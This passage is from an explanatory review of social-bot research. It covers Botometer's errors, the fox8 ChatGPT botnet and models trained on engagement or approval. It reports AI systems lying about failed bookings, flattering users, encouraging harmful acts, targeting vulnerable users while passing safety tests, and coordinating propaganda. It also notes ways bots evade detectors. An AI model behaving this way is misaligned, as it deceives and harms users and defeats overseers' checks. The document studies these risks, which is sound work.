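They also checked ordinary accounts that the tool had flagged. In 2019 they repeated the study of German party followers with the same threshold. The tool flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts, or 52%. They examined 109 of these and found no bots. More than a fifth had posted only once, and inactivity seems to have been a common reason for a high score. They then checked 121 accounts from a list of about 198,000 supposed bots in a study of vaccine posts. They found 116 human-run accounts with no sign of automation and five harmless automated ones.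 Many of the people were doctors or scientists, and at least two accounts were listed because they had shared an appeal for a sick dog that mentioned vaccinations.

Gallwitz and Kreil conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots among the party followers is zero. Even if every check was right, finding no bots among 109 accounts is compatible with bots making up nearly 3% of the flagged accounts, or about 7,000. They didn't check accounts that the tool had cleared, and in the vaccine sample they had to leave out 11 accounts that no longer existed, some of which Twitter may have removed for being bots. Still, their checks are strong evidence against the original estimate of about 83,000 bots among the party followers, and against any count that nobody has checked by hand.

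Botometer's makers have answered some of the criticism. They had already warned users on the tool's website not to treat every account above an arbitrary score as a bot, so researchers who did this are partly to blame. But Shao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the tool, had used a threshold of 0.5. Botometer's makers also suggested that some of the German politicians might have partly automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 and found only one who had, a woman whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter.

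The makers also released a new version in 2020, which Rauchfleisch and Kaiser agree performs better overall. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a study of Twitter bots during the pandemic, cites an AUC of 0.99 for it. But AUC doesn't account for how common bots are in the group under study, so even with a high AUC, most flagged accounts may not be bots. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser think the tool can help people who investigate accounts one at a time, but consider it too uncertain for large automated counts.

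Bessi and Ferrara, Shao and colleagues, and Vosoughi and colleagues all relied on Botometer, so its errors weaken both the claim that bots drove false news and the claim that they did not.

### The fox8 botnet

When ChatGPT refuses a forbidden request, it often calls itself an AI language model. If a bot's operator doesn't filter the output, the bot may post the refusal. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, used these refusals to find bots on Twitter. They searched for "as an ai language model" between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

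Yang and Menczer examined 100 of these accounts and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the rest kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, which imitated a real news outlet's address. All three sites had been registered within two days in February 2023 and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer selected every account that linked to any of the three, which gave them a network of 1,140.

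The accounts looked fairly ordinary. On average they had 74 followers and about 150 tweets, and most were more than seven years old. Many posted selfies that the operator had copied from other sites. They mixed original posts, replies and retweets, mostly about cryptocurrency, and replied to one another. Yang and Menczer think fixed rules determined when each account acted and ChatGPT only generated the text. If so, the accounts were not agents in the sense of choosing their own actions.

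Four in five of the 1,205 self-revealing tweets were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. Harmless instructions seldom trigger a refusal, so this doesn't mean that four in five instructions were harmful. The sample of accounts is similarly biased, because every account in it had posted the phrase at least once. It therefore represents careless operators who didn't search their own output for those five words. An operator could also avoid refusals by using an open model without safety training. The search probably exposed bots outside fox8 too. If 24 in 100 of the original accounts were bots, there were about 2,000 of them, and fox8 made up only around half.

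Botometer scored nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, gave probabilities near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's detector usually flagged the refusals, but its scores for the other tweets were spread across the whole range. Yang and Menczer averaged those scores for each account and found a threshold that separated the fox8 accounts from an equal number of human accounts fairly well.

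They then applied that threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Very short posts caused many of the errors. For example, "thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60 out of 100. The lower base rate also made a flagged account less likely to be a bot. Half of the accounts in the first test were bots, but Yang and Menczer thought that AI-written bots were still rare on Twitter.

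Coordination among the accounts revealed the network. Each account followed about 13 others in the network, with much less variation than normal friendships produce. Any two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the phrase.

Gallwitz and Kreil had written a year earlier that they had yet to see one credible example of a malicious social bot. Fox8 comes close, although it mainly promoted cryptocurrency and dubious websites and took no clear political side. Yang and Menczer add that even experts can't easily recognize a single fox8 account as a bot. Manual checks may therefore miss such bots. This is less of a problem for the accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil examined, because the tool had flagged them by 2019, when software-generated text was much less convincing.

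### Measurement after free access ended

By the time Yang and Menczer published, Twitter had suspended researchers' free access to its API, the interface through which programs collect posts and profiles. They warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or to find new bots that post AI-written text. The change hurt both defenders and critics of bot research. Varol and colleagues had used the API to collect their 14 million accounts, and Gallwitz and Kreil had used it to download the follower lists they checked.

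Old estimates have stayed in circulation since then. Wang, Lin and Wang (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, still introduce the problem with Varol and colleagues' estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots, which is based on data collected from more than ten years earlier. Other recent figures measure different things. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) cites the platform's own disclosures, which put false or spam accounts below 5% of the daily users it can earn money from. The paper also gives a figure of 43%, which appears to be the share of bots in a labelled dataset and so depends on how the dataset was assembled. *When Nobody Around Is Real* (2026) cites an estimate by Lynnette Ng and Kathleen Carley that bots produce roughly 20% of social media conversation about global events. That is a share of posts on selected subjects, and a small number of very active accounts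 could produce it. None of these figures is a good estimate of how many accounts on X are bots today.

Detector developers also depend on datasets from before the change. One of the largest, TwiBot-22, covers a million Twitter users. Its compilers labeled them by combining eight hand-written rules with the output of seven existing classifiers, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025). A new detector can therefore score well on it partly by reproducing older detectors' mistakes.

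*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that standard tests also often exaggerate detectors' performance by comparing bots with randomly chosen people. It recommends using very active humans instead, since they are the ones a detector is likely to confuse with bots. It also recommends training on past elections and testing on current debates, or training on X and testing on another platform such as Mastodon. These tests are much closer to how detectors would be used, including by a platform deciding which accounts to suspend.

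Some of the newest work returns to detecting bots by their text. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), researchers had language models imitate real users' posts and trained classifiers to recognise the imitations. They report high accuracy on real-world data that differed from the training data. This is more encouraging than what Yang and Menczer found in 2023, but a real-world test can include only bots that someone has already exposed, which may be easier to detect than the rest.

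Public suspicion is a poor way to detect or count bots. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) examines which accounts people submit to Botometer, and notes that bot operators have a reason to seek engagement because X shares advertising revenue. But its data show which accounts people suspect rather than which ones are bots, and Gallwitz and Kreil cite an experiment in which people were more likely to suspect a bot behind political views they opposed.

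Looking for coordination remains the most promising way to detect networks like fox8, although agents that vary their behaviour could make coordination harder to spot. This approach offers little help in detecting a single loosely instructed agent, which has no partners. The agents that Wilson and colleagues ran on Moltbook woke about every 20 minutes. A detector could pick up that rhythm, but an owner can easily make the timer irregular.

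## Why an agent with a badly specified goal might manipulate people

A loosely instructed agent could manipulate people without anyone wanting it to, if manipulation helps it reach its goal and nothing in that goal counts against manipulation. Researchers have reproduced parts of this theory by training language models. It is less clear how far it applies to the agents now on social platforms, because most of them follow written instructions and aren't retrained on the reactions they get.

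### A reward that leaves out welfare

Suppose an agent chooses between possible posts. Each post *a* gets some measured engagement, E(a), and has some effect on readers' welfare, W(a). The designer cares about both and would like the agent to maximise

E(a) + w × W(a),

where *w* is the number of replies that one unit of welfare is worth to the designer. But replies are easy to count and welfare isn't, so the agent's reward contains only E(a).

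The following numbers are purely illustrative. A calm post earns 2 replies and adds 1 unit of welfare, while a provocative post earns 3 replies and costs 2 units. An agent that maximises engagement always provokes, giving up three units of welfare for one extra reply. If the reward included welfare, the calm post would win when

2 + w > 3 − 2w,

that is, when *w* exceeds one third.

Adding welfare to the reward helps only if someone can measure it. If the platform detects just a quarter of the harm, the provocative post seems to do 0.5 units of harm, and *w* has to exceed two thirds. If the platform detects neither the harm nor the benefit, no weight is large enough.

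The example also assumes that provocation earns more replies. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) found that negative posts drew more comments even on Moltbook, where the accounts are supposed to be agents. Better evidence about people comes from Twitter, whose recommender ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets the recommender would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of them in random order.

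The tweets the recommender chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Participants felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading the recommender's choices. They slightly preferred its tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed.

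Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted to see, as a rough substitute for welfare. Anger and hostility fell, but mainly because the new ranking removed tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. An improved reward can therefore still leave out something important, such as contact with people who disagree. The study measured only immediate reactions. The paper cites an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that changed the ranking for up to three months and found no significant effect on hostility between parties.

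### Changing what people want

The example treats readers' tastes as fixed. An agent that deals with the same people for weeks might get more engagement by changing those tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the person's reward function depend on a "cognitive state" θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Leaving out the rest of the environment, a system that always tries to please the person as they currently are maximises

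R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂) + … + R(θ_H, a_H),

where *a* is the system's action at each step and *H* is the number of steps. Each action can also alter the next θ.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want it, so the first showing earns −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each later showing at +100. If doing nothing earns zero, the total is

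−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2),

which is positive for any horizon longer than two steps. The best policy under this objective is to convert Bob, and by the end he approves.

Scoring every action by Bob's original preferences would protect him here. But if he already believed in conspiracies when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy content and might stop him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either permits influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system often shouldn't act at all. Which influence is acceptable can't be determined from the mathematics alone, because the same numbers would describe good teaching if the content were piano lessons that Bob disliked at first.

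A simulation gives some idea of how much engagement this strategy could gain. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who were easier to engage when they had certain tastes, because those tastes made their choices more predictable. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement and moved users' tastes strongly towards one spot. A short-sighted recommender scored 5.71 and moved them less. Judged by users' initial tastes, however, the long-term recommender's selections scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one's scored 1.99.

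The researchers then penalised the long-term recommender for moving users' tastes away from their starting point, or from where they would have gone with random recommendations. Its value, judged by users' original tastes, rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28. The researchers call this loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, and a company that sells advertising might disagree. They also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive, so the result shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is.

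### When an incentive becomes manipulation

Carroll and colleagues (2023) discuss four criteria for identifying manipulation: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't insist that every definition include all four.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. One can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of what causes what. If a path in the diagram runs from the agent's action to its reward through a person's state of mind, the agent has an incentive to control that state. In the example of the two posts, the path runs from the post to the reader's anger and then to the reply. The incentive is stronger if the agent can influence people with little effort, and a longer horizon gives it more chances to do so.

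Carroll and colleagues use *intent* in a limited sense that requires something like planning. One test is to change how the world responds and see whether the system adapts. For example, if angry readers stopped replying, an agent that had been angering them to get replies should stop. An agent that merely imitates angry writing would probably carry on.

Covertness and harm are difficult to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they noticed a system's influence, but people may not understand how the system works, and the question may suggest an answer. To measure harm, researchers need to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system. A person's earlier views are a poor baseline, because people regularly change their minds and often benefit from it. The simulation used random recommendations as the baseline, but nobody knows how well they represent life without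 a recommender.

The provocative post meets the criteria for incentive and harm, but it isn't necessarily manipulative. A rude argument posted under an honest label hides nothing, although it may still work by making people too angry to think. The theory therefore also has to explain why an agent would go from harmful posts to deceptive or manipulative ones. An engagement reward is the same whether the agent gets a reply honestly or dishonestly, so the agent has no reason to avoid dishonest methods if they work better. Whether training actually finds those methods is an empirical question.

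### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, the model held conversations, the users approved or disapproved, and the researchers retrained the model to produce more of what had earned approval. Before this training, the model had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations.

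Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when a user wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the model told users the booking had succeeded. It left out the drawbacks when users were considering something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. The same pattern appeared in Gemma-2 models, including one over three times as large.

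The simulated users rewarded bad advice because the researchers had designed them to, so part of this result comes from the setup. In the more important experiment, only 2% of the therapy users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while still advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the descriptions didn't say outright that those users were gullible.

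This kind of targeting would be easy to miss. Using the illustrative welfare numbers from earlier, suppose a model raises welfare by 1 unit for each of 98% of users and lowers it by 2 units for each of the other 2%. Average welfare is 0.94, only slightly below the 1.00 for a model that treats everyone well. In the experiment, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

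Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though they improved the test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering stopped the lies but led the model to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

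Williams and colleagues did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a separate study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. That study makes the basic mechanism more credible, but doesn't show that real users would reward the much worse behaviour in these simulations. Longer conversations of up to ten steps didn't noticeably increase the harm, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

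### Training to win an audience

In a related experiment on competition for attention, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two open models write social media posts about 1,024 news articles. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different personas, who compared two posts at a time and picked one. The researchers then trained each model on the posts that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. They ran similar contests with sales pitches and election messages.

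After training with the second method, the model Qwen won 57.5% of its social media contests against its earlier self. GPT-4o checked the messages for problems before and after training, with these results:

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
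| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in election messages | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in election messages | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in Qwen's disinformation on social media, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama also won more contests after training, but its disinformation in the same task fell by more than a quarter. Even after training, Qwen produced less disinformation than Llama had before training, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the competition.

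Still, nine of the ten comparisons in the table went in the harmful direction, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The reason is less certain. In one example, the trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. The model may have learned to exaggerate because it wins readers, or retraining may have made it less accurate in general, as can happen with small models. Comparing it with the model before training can't distinguish between these explanations.

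El and Zou tested one result with people, who chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). So training on a simulated audience can make text more appealing to a real one. They didn't test whether people also prefer the false posts, which matters most to the argument here.

### Companies that train on user reactions

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control. About 500 million people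 used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

This is probably the best real example of the mechanism that Williams and colleagues studied, although it isn't a clean test, because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user data.

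Meta has trained chat characters for engagement more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and those rankings provided the main reward. Meta also chose some training examples by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. In week-long tests with real users, seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

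The work shows that a large platform has both the data and the commercial motive to optimise social AI for engagement, which makes the concern about such training less hypothetical. The increase in engagement doesn't show that the characters manipulated anyone. The models also became much better at staying in character, which could explain why people talked to them more.

### Agents that nobody trains on engagement

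The strongest evidence so far comes from models that developers retrained on approval or preference. This evidence doesn't apply directly to a typical OpenClaw agent on Moltbook, because the replies it gets don't change its model.

Even if the agents themselves learn nothing, their owners can do the optimising. Owners can keep the agents that attract attention, copy their personality files and rewrite the rest. Suppose, again for illustration, that one agent in ten is provocative and that owners copy agents in proportion to their replies. If each provocative agent gets three replies and each calm agent gets two, the ratio of provocative to calm agents grows by half in each round. Provocative agents become the majority after six rounds and exceed 90% after eleven. OpenAI made a similar kind of selection when it launched a model because trial users liked it.

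There is little direct evidence that owners on social platforms copy the most successful agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) found that accounts with irregular posting times, which it treats as a sign of human influence, were concentrated in promotion and spam. One group of 118 identical posts offered "Karma for Karma". This suggests that some owners use agents to chase attention, but not that they copy the agents that get the most.

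Agents might also respond to rewards through their memory or the recent history in their input. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that Moltbook agents posted more after their most upvoted post, and that highly upvoted agents drifted further from their stated personas. It measures activity as the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. That share would also be high if early posts got more votes, so it is weak evidence that upvotes made agents post more. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found only limited drift in what agents wrote about over time.

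Selection by owners is also likely to be cruder than training, because it can favour only variants that someone has already written, and owners see mostly public reactions. It could easily produce agents that are more provocative or needier. It seems much less likely to produce a model that identifies 2% of users and treats them differently, which took training on many thousands of simulated conversations.

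But a goal in a prompt may be enough to produce some deception without any selection. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested sometimes used manipulative cues even when told not to deceive. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), agents ran competing businesses and emailed one another, and nothing in the set-up was designed to provoke dishonesty. A classifier judged 12.6% of 2,583 emails to be misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims that the agents could have checked. Agents were more likely to send such emails when stock was low and after receiving one themselves. More capable models were no less likely to send them. The exact rate may not apply elsewhere, because these agents wrote only to other agents and only one person checked the classifier's judgements.

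Manipulation and other harmful conduct may not always increase an agent's reward. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, a score that posts earn on Reddit, and risked having harmful posts removed. The three agents that made the fewest harmful choices took the top three places, while the two that made the most finished last. Nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. Unlike in the example of the calm and provocative posts, the reward favoured good behaviour, but several agents behaved badly anyway. Penalties also didn't correct the models with middling safety behaviour. Moderation can make harmful posts reduce an agent's reward, but an agent that doesn't learn from its losses may keep posting them until someone changes its instructions or removes it.

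## Simulations of bots and AI agents in social networks

Researchers can't ethically release manipulative accounts into a real network to study the effects, so they simulate the network instead. In a rule-based model, each person's opinion is a number, and a formula changes it when the person encounters other opinions. In a language-model simulation, each user is a language model with a written persona, and the users post and reply to one another in ordinary language. Rule-based models are easy to analyse but leave out what people say. Language-model simulations include the arguments users exchange, but it is much harder to work out why the users' stated opinions change.

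### How one assumption can decide the result

Imagine a network in which everyone sees everyone else's opinion. People all start at 0, and 2% of the accounts are bots that always express an opinion of 1. At each step, people move 10% of the way towards the average of all accounts. If people's current opinion is *x*, that average is 0.98x + 0.02, and their next opinion is

x + 0.1 × (0.98x + 0.02 − x) = x + 0.002 × (1 − x).

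The gap between people and bots shrinks by 0.2% per step, so it halves in about 346 steps, and everyone eventually ends up at 1. The number of bots affects only the speed. Even with a single bot among 10,000 accounts, everyone would end up at 1, though it would take about 69,000 steps to bring people halfway. The steps have no fixed length. If a step is an hour, 346 steps take about two weeks, and if it is a day, they take almost a year.

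This is a version of the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly average the opinions around them. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, also describe the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which adds stubbornness by keeping people partly attached to their starting opinions. If each person gives half the weight to their starting opinion of 0 and half to the current average, opinions stop moving when

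x = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.98x + 0.02),

which gives x = 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.02. The bots that converted everyone in the first version now have almost no effect. The same calculation with other weights gives:

| Weight on a person's starting opinion | Where people's opinions settle |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.66 |
| 2% | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.02 |

When people give little weight to their initial opinions, the outcome depends roughly on how that weight compares with the share of bots. If the two are equal, people end up about halfway between their initial opinions and the bots' position. Judging whether a 2% share of bots is dangerous therefore requires knowing how stubborn people are about the subject, which the simulation can't determine.

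The bots' effect depends on the model's rule for how people update their opinions. In bounded-confidence models, people listen only to opinions fairly close to their own. If they ignore opinions more than 0.5 away from theirs, the bots in this example have no effect.

### Rule-based models of bots

Bots might also change what people are willing to say without changing what they think. According to the *spiral of silence* theory, people who believe they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their side look even smaller and silences more of them. Bots never fall silent, so they can start this process by making one side look bigger than it is. Björn Ross and colleagues (2019) modelled this in *Are Social Bots a Real Threat?* In a highly polarised network, bots making up only 2–4% of the participants could tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending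 on their position and on how densely connected the network was.

A small influence should have the most effect in a polarised network, so the figure probably doesn't apply to subjects on which most people agree. But the mechanism weakens the reassuring survey evidence about Russia's Internet Research Agency, because a survey of people's views could miss an effect on who speaks up.

In *The Strength of Weak Bots*, Marijn Keijzer and Michael Mäs (2021) found that bots can spread their views further when they influence their contacts less strongly. They added bots to a model by Robert Axelrod in which people become more alike when they interact, but interact less the more they differ. A bot with a strong influence pulls its contacts so far from their friends that the friends stop listening to them. A weaker bot leaves its contacts similar enough to their friends to pass on the bot's views.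 Low direct reach therefore doesn't prove that bots are harmless, at least if people really do stop listening to friends who have changed.

The Indiana University model in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019) deals with the quality of information instead of opinions. Its simulated accounts either post something new or reshare an item from a feed of limited length. Each item has a quality and an appeal, and users choose what to reshare by its appeal. The two are equal for items that people create. Items from bots have zero quality but are at least as appealing as those from people.

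The study compared three tactics for bots, which were gaining more followers, making their posts more appealing, and targeting people with many followers. Gaining followers did the most damage. The average quality of information fell abruptly once a typical person followed about 1% of the bots, and beyond that point the appeal of the bots' posts made little difference. With 1,000 bots, a typical person would have to follow ten of them to reach this threshold, which seems like a lot.

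Targeting popular accounts added little harm below the threshold when new posts were plentiful. Above the threshold, it reduced the harm because the bots' posts piled up in popular users' limited feeds, while less popular users saw fewer of them. This result depends on measuring average quality across all users, and a campaign that wanted to reach a few journalists would judge its success differently.

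Lou and colleagues also compared the model with data from Facebook and Twitter, where reliable and unreliable articles had been about equally popular. The model could reproduce this pattern with a few bots but not without them. When the bots had more followers or more appealing posts, low-quality items could also spread further than good ones, as Vosoughi and colleagues had found for false news. The failure without bots is some evidence for the model, because in principle it could have matched the data without them. But with bots included, suitable settings let the model fit either finding, so neither fit is much evidence about the number or influence of real bots.

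The researchers also reproduced a pattern in which human sharing of unreliable articles grew faster than bot sharing. To do this, they set the share of bots that people follow to 50%, far above the threshold. The real data came from Twitter accounts that Botometer had sorted into people and bots, so Botometer's errors affect this comparison too. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics* (Truong, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses a later version of the model that replaces the artificial network with a real one, although the users' behaviour is still simulated.

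### Campaigns by language-model agents

In a rule-based model, the researcher must decide how the bots cooperate. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents would develop ways of cooperating on their own. Their simulated platform resembled X and had 50 users, all running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election, and half of these leaned towards the campaign's side.

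In one condition, the campaign agents received only the goal. In another, their prompts also named their teammates. In a third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which a separate agent combined into a shared plan. Each condition ran three times for 50 rounds, with these average results:

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Shared plan |
|---|---|---|---|
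| Campaign agents' reshares that went to one another's posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaign agents reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Reshares by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that telling agents who their teammates were worked nearly as well as letting them plan together. The first column seems at least as important, because agents that didn't know their teammates already directed 82% of their reshares to one another. This may reflect similarity more than coordination, since ten copies of one model with the same instructions will probably like the same posts. The ordinary users' posts were much less alike (about 0.62), but those users had different personas. A better comparison would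 be ten agents with a shared harmless goal.

It is also unclear how much direction the agents had. The researchers write that they gave no explicit coordination guidelines, but in their appendix they describe the prompt naming the teammates as one that added "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the improvement over the first condition may come partly from telling the agents to cooperate.

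The campaign reached ordinary users mainly through reshares. Users who already favored its position picked up the hashtag quickly, often the first time they interacted with a campaign agent, while opponents took longer. Better coordination produced more reshares but no more comments, and the audience didn't become more diverse. The researchers point out that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it, so the simulation provides evidence about how a campaign's material spreads but very little about whether it persuades people.

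The campaign also had unusually favourable conditions. It controlled a fifth of all accounts, ten times the share of bots in the worked example, and each user could receive up to 100 recommended posts per round on a platform with only 50 users. For the version published at The Web Conference in April 2026, Orlando and colleagues increased the repetitions to ten and added a run with 500 agents. The university reports that the larger run gave consistent results, but the campaign still controlled a fifth of the accounts (100 of 500).

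Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, says that such automated campaigns are "already technically possible", but cautions that the study is only a simulation (Ballon, 2026, *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*). The results support his claim in the narrow sense that agents can write a campaign's posts and boost one another without a person approving each action. But people still chose the goal, and the agents didn't have to avoid suspension or attract a real audience.

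### Polarisation with and without manipulators

A manipulator may simply want to make people more extreme, whichever side they are on. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, simulated this mainly with GPT-4.1-mini, on networks from Twitter and Reddit. At each step, one user writes a post reflecting its current opinion, a number from −1 to 1, and each follower reads the post and reports a new opinion. The researchers converted up to six users into manipulators by moving them to the extreme they already leaned towards and making them post more often.

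Even small numbers of manipulators increased polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions. The increase was much larger when manipulators never changed their own views. Manipulators spread across communities increased polarisation more than those chosen for having many followers, which fits the Indiana finding that broad reach matters more than popular targets.

"A few manipulators" may be misleading, because a manipulator that never changed its views also had the highest possible activity level. In a hypothetical network of 500 users with an average activity level of 0.1, six users who became manipulators with a level of 1 would make up 1.2% of users but write about 11% of the posts. One of the more successful defences was to make everyone else more active, which suggests that the manipulators' effect depended partly on how much they posted.

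The other defences included showing users neutral posts, adding connections between users, filtering extreme content and appointing moderators. Most reduced the damage, but they generally didn't bring polarisation down to what it was without manipulators. Moderators who always argued against the local majority helped during an attack but could increase polarisation when there was no attack. A platform that can't tell whether it is under attack would therefore have trouble knowing when to use such moderators.

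Some problems that people blame on manipulative bots also appear without them. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) built a minimal platform where language-model users could post, repost and follow one another. The platform had no manipulators, but its users still separated into partisan groups, a small elite received most of the attention, and more polarised users gained extra reach. The researchers then tested six proposed remedies, including chronological feeds and algorithms that favour posts with appeal across political divides. The improvements were modest, and some outcomes got worse.

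Larooij and Törnberg suggest that these patterns may come from a feedback loop in which emotional reposting determines who gains followers and therefore what people see next. If they are right, finding these patterns on a real platform is not evidence that manipulators caused them, and removing every bot might leave the patterns largely unchanged. But this explanation comes from simulated users, who may repost for different reasons than people do.

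### What changes a language model's opinion

Probine and colleagues tested whether the classical formulas can describe language models' opinions. They had groups of 30 agents discuss climate change, vaccines or gun control, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used software to convert each post into a number from −1 (full disagreement) to 1 (full agreement), then fitted several formulas to the changes in these numbers. Adding a pull towards one opinion that depended on the model and the topic helped most, reducing the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%.

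Stubbornness, which had determined the outcome of the worked example, was almost absent. The weight on an agent's starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompt restated that opinion before every post. For several combinations of model and topic, a formula that ignored the neighbours gave some of the most accurate predictions.

The fitted values for Llama on gun control show how strong the pull can be. The weight on the starting opinion is 0.038 and the weight on the built-in opinion, which is 0.85, is 0.289. The agents' current opinions and those of their neighbours take up the rest. If every agent starts at −1, the formula predicts that the group will settle at

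(0.038 × −1 + 0.289 × 0.85) ÷ (0.038 + 0.289) ≈ 0.63.

The whole group goes from full disagreement to fairly strong agreement without any agent trying to manipulate it. A simulated campaign that pushed in the same direction would therefore look very effective, and one that pushed the other way would look ineffective. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing each campaign with a run that has no manipulators, as Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues did, and by testing campaigns for both sides. Probine and colleagues add that the shift may come partly from the prompts or from the way the software scores posts, so it doesn't necessarily reflect an opinion the model holds.

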